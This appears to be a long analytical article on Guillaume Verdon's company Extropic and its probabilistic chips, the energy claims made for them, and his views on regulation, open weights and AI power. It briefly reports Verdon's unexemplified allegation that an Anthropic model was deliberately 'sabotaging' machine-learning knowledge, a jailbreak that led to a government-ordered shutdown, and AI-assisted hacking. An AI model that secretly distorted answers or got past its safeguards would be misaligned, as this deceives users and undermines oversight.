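Verdon founded Extropic in 2022 with Trevor McCourt, his former colleague on TFQ. The company raised a $14.1 million seed round in 2023. Its early design used superconducting circuits, which work only at very low temperatures. In *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Verdon said that a superconductor might be "the most efficient thermodynamic system imaginable", but that the cooling makes it impractical for phones and other devices. Extropic switched to ordinary transistors, which existing factories can make in bulk.

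In October 2025 Extropic revealed a test chip called X0 and a desktop system, XTR-0, that connects X0 to a conventional processor. According to the company's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025), tests on X0 largely confirmed its models of transistor noise and showed that its circuits worked. The pbits responded to the control voltage as intended, and other circuits selected among several options or produced voltages that followed a bell curve. Extropic also reports successful tests of X0 variants made at two factories. It has shipped dozens of XTR-0 systems and run small programs on them, but says X0 is too small to be commercially useful.

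The next chip, Z1, is much larger. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), it has about 269,000 pbits, each connected to 16 others, on a chip less than 12 millimetres across that uses under one watt. Extropic has "taped out" Z1 (finished its design for manufacture) and plans early access in 2027. It also plans a cluster of more than a billion pbits that year, which would need about 3,700 chips.

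As of September 2026, Extropic's energy figures for Z1 were still estimates based on tests of similar pbits in X0.

### "Up to 10,000x"

Extropic's best-known number comes from the work of Jelinčič and colleagues. The task was to generate small images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard test set, with every pixel reduced to black or white. The team simulated a 70 by 70 grid of pbits on GPUs. The largest model went through eight rounds of noise removal, and the energy estimate allowed 250 Gibbs updates in each. At about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per pbit per update, the total is

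8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules per image.

For comparison, the team ran several kinds of image generator on Nvidia A100 GPUs and scored quality by how closely the statistics of generated images matched those of real ones. One kind, the variational autoencoder, used 0.06 to 2.5 millijoules per image, with better images using more energy. That is about 3,000 to 130,000 times the estimate for the chip, so "10,000" is a rough figure that depends on the image quality chosen.

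The team measured only a small part of the chip's 2 femtojoules on actual silicon. It built the circuit that produces random bits, which used about 0.35 femtojoules per bit, and estimated the rest, including the wiring between pbits and the clock that keeps them in step. The team concedes that its model almost certainly underestimates the energy a finished device would use, though usually by less than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold error would leave a thousandfold advantage, so this is not the most serious problem.

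The method is harder to extend beyond tiny black-and-white pictures. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the team added a conventional neural network to translate between images and pbits. The combination matched a purely conventional generator whose network was about ten times as large. The estimated saving in total energy was about tenfold, a thousandth of the headline figure, because the remaining network still used energy at the usual rate. If a tenth of the original work has to stay on a GPU, even a pbit chip that used no energy could cut the total only tenfold.

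Adding pbits doesn't solve this by itself. In the simulations, extra pbits helped only when each one also had more connections, and otherwise could make the images worse. More connections require more wiring, which uses more energy. The team calls it naive to expect a hardware-friendly layout to handle any dataset.

Extropic has since said that its software can deliver "up to 10,000x" greater efficiency "for the right workloads". That wording is defensible only if readers know how narrow the tested workload was.

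### "Over 100x" for language models

On September 4, 2026, Extropic turned to a more valuable market, language models. Its *Z1T* (2026) describes small models loosely based on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Each output of a layer in an ordinary transformer can draw on every input, but in Z1T it draws on only four, because each number takes four pbits and a Z1 pbit has 16 connections. An FPGA, a reprogrammable digital chip, does the work that Z1 can't.

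Extropic estimates that this system would use 294.5 nanojoules per token (a word or part of a word). An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed would use 139 times as much, which is the source of the "over 100x" figure. The ratio falls to 28 at 50% of peak and 14 at full speed. Extropic notes that large language models typically reach around 40%, which would give a ratio of about 35. Extropic's own small model ran at 0.006% of peak when the H100 handled one token at a time, so assuming 10% isn't unfair to the H100 in that case. But companies usually process many requests together, which makes GPUs much more efficient.

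The estimate also leaves out the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary to choose the next one. When Extropic includes that step on the FPGA, the total rises to about 136.4 microjoules, more than 460 times the headline figure.

The GPU has to do this step too. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the model represents each one with 512 numbers. Using Extropic's figure for energy per operation, scoring them on an H100 at 10% of peak adds about 91 microjoules, bringing the GPU's total to about 132 microjoules. The advantage therefore disappears for the complete model. Extropic suggests giving the last step to a GPU or another accelerator. Doing that on the same H100 would save about 30% of the energy overall.

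This is partly because the model is small. In a larger model, the last step takes a much smaller share of the work, about 5% in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. If Z1T works at that size, the saving could be much greater.

The best Z1T models Extropic has trained so far perform worse than the smallest GPT-2, with a loss of about 4.3 against 3.4. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 74 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 30. Extropic projects that Z1T could match the smallest GPT-2 with about 50 times more training computation, which is ten times what it estimates an ordinary transformer needs.

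That gap also affects the energy comparison. The H100 runs Z1T too, including all the multiplications by zero that Z1 skips. Extropic correctly replies that GPUs gain little from skipping scattered zeros, but a GPU owner would choose a model designed for GPUs. An ordinary transformer of the same quality would probably be smaller and use less energy. The estimate also omits the energy needed to move data between Z1 and the FPGA, and does not include the number of Z1 chips the model would need.

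The FPGA accounts for 97% of the estimated energy, and Extropic argues that a future chip could take over much of the FPGA's work and reach 1,000x. Z1 was designed before the company considered transformers, so there is probably room for improvement. Extropic has released one trained model and its training recipes, so outsiders can check the model's quality now, but they will need working chips to check the energy estimate.

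### Outside views and rival machines

The Quantum Insider, in *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, reviewed the 2026 journal version of the image work and stressed that only the random-number circuit had been built. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Communications of the ACM that thermodynamic computing is about where the transistor was at its invention and will probably take decades to reach its full potential. David Atienza Alonso of the Swiss university EPFL expects large gains for some uses but considers scaling to large language models an unsolved problem. Both were judging the field as a whole and had not tested Extropic's chips.

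The best measured results come from a competitor, UC Santa Barbara. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine that Navid Anjum Aadit, Kerem Çamsarı and their colleagues built by networking 18 chips. It is already almost four times the size of a single Z1. The paper reports that the machine reached a target solution to an optimisation problem 17 to 25 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. A smaller version, on a smaller problem, used less than 2% of the GPU's energy.

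These savings are far below 10,000x, but they come from existing hardware. The machine uses programmable digital chips, which are much less efficient than purpose-built ones, so its results don't limit what Z1 could save. The results are also for optimisation, not generative AI. Çamsarı has co-founded a startup, Flucta, to sell probabilistic hardware for running AI models. He says what matters is whether such machines can beat conventional ones on cost and speed at the tasks that suit them.

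Other groups are trying different circuits. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) simulated a system whose natural motion turns noise into handwritten digits without a neural network. This gives some independent support to the idea behind Extropic's image work. In October 2026, *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* reported a physical machine that uses continuous values instead of 0s and 1s.

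Normal Computing, a New York company, is developing chips that solve linear algebra problems using the random motion of small electrical circuits, which oscillate like connected springs. It has a commercial reason to criticise Extropic's approach, but its main objection is a good one. In *AI inference needs new hardware*, Normal Computing argues that probabilistic bits force users to train new models, when they want to run their existing models on a different machine. Z1T supports this objection. Verdon replies that today's models look the way they do because researchers designed them for GPUs, and that better ones will appear once other hardware is available. That may well happen, but until then customers would have to give up models that already work.

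### The Commerce Department's letter of intent

Extropic may get public money to test that bet. On July 29, 2026, it announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times its seed round. The money depends on a final agreement and on meeting project milestones. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the department must also carry out further checks before making any award and would receive a minority, non-controlling stake in the company.

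The money would help Extropic bring its first Z1 clusters online and measure how the chips perform on generative AI. It would also pay for Z1.5, a version made in the United States. Extropic's chips don't need the smallest transistors, so the company can use older American factories and avoid competing for the most advanced production lines, which are mostly overseas.

A government stake is at odds with Verdon's distrust of state control of AI, though he said Extropic was proud to work with the Trump administration. Officials evidently found the idea promising enough to consider funding, but they had no finished Z1 to test either. The department announced letters of intent with seven companies that day, totaling $874 million, and Extropic's was for less than a tenth of that.

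## Regulation, open source and who controls AI

Verdon's views on regulation follow from his fear of a wide gap in AI capabilities. On Manifold in June 2026, he said such a gap could end democracy even if elections continued. Whoever had the best AI could use it to predict how the public would react to any message, and so "engineer consent for anything". He also expects that if governments merge with their countries' AI labs, each country will end up with one immensely powerful AI, and that rivalry between these AIs could lead to large wars.

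Verdon distrusts concentrated power even when well-meaning people hold it, because it attracts people who want power. He considers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person who could lose the company to somebody worse. He thinks a system with many centres of power can recover when a few are corrupted, instead of failing completely as it would with only one.

Verdon wants many AIs of similar strength, so that no owner can dominate the rest. People outside the big companies therefore need open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the freedom to own computers that can run them. He distrusts most safety rules because they invite regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out.

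None of this relies on thermodynamics. Somebody who is very worried about an AI catastrophe could accept most of it, and some do.

### From the 2023 executive order to a "Second Amendment for AI"

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Verdon objected to the order. That December he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that e/acc had been pointing out that "certain proposals might be useful for regulatory capture", and that fear of AI might be a way to achieve it.

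Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but half from one that earns $10 million. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, however, spared small developers. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 69 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, ten times Extropic's seed round.

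A better objection is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches smaller developers every year, and a government that already collects reports can later demand licences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is not known whether this would have happened.

By then Verdon had his own proposal. Reason's December 2024 interview, *Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?*, introduced it as part of a plan to keep human-level AI beyond the control of any single company or government. Verdon gave more detail on Manifold. He would extend the First Amendment to "freedom of synthetic speech", meaning what AI systems write and say, so that no central body could decide what people may think. A counterpart to the Second Amendment would protect ownership of AI computing, so that a government couldn't ban GPUs for everyone but itself. He hopes everyone will eventually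 own a personal AI that keeps learning and that only they control.

A right to own computers would protect people against confiscation, but it would do little to narrow the gap between them and the largest companies. The Second Amendment limits governments. A company with 100,000 GPUs would keep its lead over a person with one, and a single H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. For most people, owning AI hardware means running a model that someone else trained at great expense and released for free. The balance of power Verdon wants depends on companies continuing to release such models, which his amendment wouldn't require.

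Verdon also has a financial interest in a right to own AI computing, because it would protect the market for Extropic's chips, and he admits to being biased about those chips. Molly White of Citation Needed observes that Silicon Valley's philosophies all seem to recommend whatever makes their followers rich. This doesn't make Verdon wrong, but his proposals deserve the same suspicion he asks people to apply to safety proposals from companies that would gain from them.

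### The regulation Verdon would accept

Verdon told Manifold that he once wanted pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that the top of a large system should exert little control because little information reaches it. He likes the example of the Federal Reserve, which sets only the interest rate and leaves other decisions to companies. He could imagine some AI regulation along those lines, but he thought every proposal at the time had the wrong scope and preferred no regulation until people understand how the technology works. He trusts companies more than governments to adapt, since bad management puts a company out of business but can persist in a government for decades.

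The Federal Reserve is an awkward example for Verdon, who opposed the 2023 order, because the order's single computing threshold is about as close to one dial as AI policy has come. If the reason to wait is that nobody understands the technology, requiring the largest developers to report what they have built seems a sensible way to shorten the wait.

Verdon also accepts a larger role for law than the slogan "accelerate or die" suggests. He told Fridman that he accepts holding those who deploy AI legally liable, and he conceded to Connor Leahy that some technologies might deserve a ban.

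### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

In June 2026 Verdon accused Anthropic of using AI research to get ahead and then making it harder for others to follow, which he called "pulling up the ladder". On Manifold he said that Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, was "literally sabotaging" knowledge of machine learning, and he warned that a company could quietly distort knowledge of other subjects in the same way.

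He gave no example of a distorted answer. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), described safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Rival researchers may dislike this limit, but they can know about it and use something else. Secretly giving them wrong answers would be much worse, and a strong reason to prefer models that people can inspect and run themselves.

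On June 12 the Department of Commerce went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the administration blamed a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon had reported to it. Officials complained that Amodei had explained why he saw no need for a shutdown instead of treating the problem as serious, as they wanted. The Information's *Trump Lifts Claude Fable 5 Ban, Anthropic Preps Agent in Microsoft Teams* (2026) reported the end of the Fable ban on July 1. Verdon meant this episode when he referred that month to "the Anthropic ban".

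Verdon told Manifold that concentrating so much capability in one company had backfired on Anthropic, and that the trouble wouldn't have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had had equally strong models. Customers could have switched, but the department could have sent the same letter to all three companies. The shutdown is better evidence for open weights, since no government can switch off a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Critics of open weights worry about this because nobody can recall a dangerous model either.

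Less than seven weeks after that order, the same department announced its letter of intent to take a minority stake in Extropic. Verdon had just told Manifold that AI labs and the state should "remain separate", and that governments were the "last people" he wanted in charge of AI. The stake wouldn't strictly break that principle, because Extropic mainly designs chips and the government wouldn't control it. But it would give officials a way to pressure the company, especially if the money arrives in stages.

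On Manifold, Verdon described himself as aligned with the current administration and approved of its AI policy so far. That approval covers only the people now in office. He warned that somebody worse might later take over Anthropic, and the same could happen to a government that owns shares.

### The debate with Vitalik Buterin

Vitalik Buterin shares much of Verdon's fear of concentrated power but disagrees with him about speed. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) expects technology to make the future far brighter and rejects keeping the world roughly as it is. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as the amount, because some technologies reliably do more good than others, and some reduce the harm that others cause. In his view, people have to choose these technologies because the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to them.

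Vitalik Buterin calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralized". It would first speed up technologies that make protection easier without putting anyone in charge of everyone else, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), published on March 25, brought the two together for an hour and 38 minutes. Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto, part of Marc Andreessen's investment firm, joined them with Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs. The conversation covered open hardware, AI that runs on people's own machines, autonomous agents and whether cryptocurrency networks could help humans and AIs trust each other. Both men want progress, and both see open source as protection against a few organisations controlling AI. The programme presented their main disagreement as whether anyone can steer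 acceleration at all.

Buterin objects to the hope that competing AIs will keep one another in check. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If one AI starts with an ability of 1.1 and another with 1, and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If each instead grows at a rate proportional to the square of its ability, the leader is 22% ahead when the follower has doubled, and eleven times as capable when the follower has grown tenfold. A sudden breakthrough would be worse still if it let the first company to find it take over all the others before anyone could respond.

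Verdon expects ordinary exponential growth, so he can reply that the ratio will hold. His politics therefore depend on his forecast. If a fast takeoff happens instead, open competition could produce the single dominant AI that he fears most.

Buterin has also described a way to slow AI development. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he preferred to start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running, and each approval would have to cover all the chips or none, so that nobody could exempt particular ones.

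Verdon gave his fullest reply to ideas of this kind on Manifold, three months after the debate. He said that even if the United States and China signed a pause, both would secretly carry on because the rewards are too great. Enforcing a ban, he argued, would mean monitoring "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement, and banning whole branches of knowledge. He rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons, which he considers purely destructive, because he thinks intelligence can be used to defend as well as attack. He would counter a dangerous AI with a better one that strengthens computer networks and protects people against disease.

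The worry about cheating is serious, since a secret programme in either country could decide the race. Training in a basement is less of a problem for now, because training a frontier model on one chip would take thousands of years, and a data centre that could do it in months is hard to hide. If Extropic or a competitor succeeds in making much more efficient chips on a large scale, the kind of control Buterin describes will become harder to enforce, and Verdon's objection will become stronger, partly because of his own work.

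Verdon seems to hold both positions on steering. He told Manifold that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", and later in the same interview that the world is "way more steerable than you think". The two statements are compatible if he means that people can change the direction of technology but can't halt it. That view would put him close to Buterin, and it fits his career, since he has tried to steer public opinion towards lighter regulation and engineers towards a new kind of chip. He and Buterin would still disagree about whether to hold back some technologies while defences catch up, and whether anyone could do so without creating the central power they both oppose.

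Buterin hasn't grown more trusting of the big labs since then. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, published on December 1, 2026, reports his criticism of "Plan C", in which safety-minded labs would race ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He argued that this would concentrate decisions about AI and breed mistrust among the labs. He wants more investment in defence and wider access to open-weight models, and Verdon could agree with both.

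### Whether open models keep up

In 2023 Verdon expected open models to trail the closed ones closely, and so far they have. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap is wider in computer security, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

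These estimates leave out models that the leading labs keep to themselves, so those labs' lead is larger than the gap between released products. A given lag also matters more as progress gets faster. A three-month lag puts the leader about 1.4 times ahead if capability doubles every six months, and eight times ahead if it doubles every month.

Kimi is Chinese, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's estimate. Verdon wants open models to limit the power of American companies and the American government, but the strongest ones now come from companies that answer to the Chinese government. Anyone who has downloaded these models can keep using them, but future versions depend on decisions that Americans don't control. If the Chinese releases stopped, the gap would immediately double.

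Not many people can run the best models at home either. Kimi K2, an earlier model from the same company, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, these take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model entirely on H100s takes at least seven of them. Businesses and universities can afford to buy or rent them. Open weights give everyone else a choice of companies to rent from, which is valuable but well short of the personal AI Verdon describes.

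### Whether wide access helps defenders

Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 tested Verdon's claim that better AI is the antidote to harmful AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that the methods had become faster, cheaper and more persistent but were not new, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

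This partly supports Verdon's position. The defences exist, and most don't require a frontier model. Restricting open weights wouldn't have stopped the attackers who used resold access, although a company can cut off a stolen account.

But many organisations don't follow good security practice, and cheap attacks make it worthwhile to target small ones that attackers used to ignore. A hospital with no security staff isn't on equal terms with its attackers just because it has the same model, since it still needs somebody to install the updates. Buterin's approach suits this problem better because it would pay for defence directly, while Verdon mostly expects defence to follow from access.

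The lag in open models may help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Open models take six or seven months to catch up, which is enough time to fix many flaws if the people who maintain the software are among those selected. Under Verdon's ideal of equal access, attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders. His objection to letting one company choose the defenders still stands, but letting a public body choose them, or giving the model to many more organisations, might partly address it.

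Defense is also easier in computer security than in biology, because a company can repair software within days, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. The British findings give little reason to expect defenders to do as well against an engineered virus.

### The proposals to slow down

On November 30, 2026, two leading labs made proposals of the kind Verdon had argued against in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), The Next Web reported a broader plan from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, under which labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

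Verdon's charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit Anthropic's six-week delay very well. The delay binds only Anthropic, and if open developers kept working through it, they could make up almost half of a three-month lag behind Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's plan is closer to what Verdon fears, because the leading companies would help decide how far anyone may go. But it would also rely on a single measure, how well a model predicts text, which resembles the one dial he admires in the Federal Reserve. By his own standard, much would depend on who sets the limit and whether it applies to open-weight developers outside the agreement. Exempt developers could overtake the labs that signed, but covering them would mean enforcing the limit against companies in both China and the United States, and Verdon has said he doesn't believe either country would comply.
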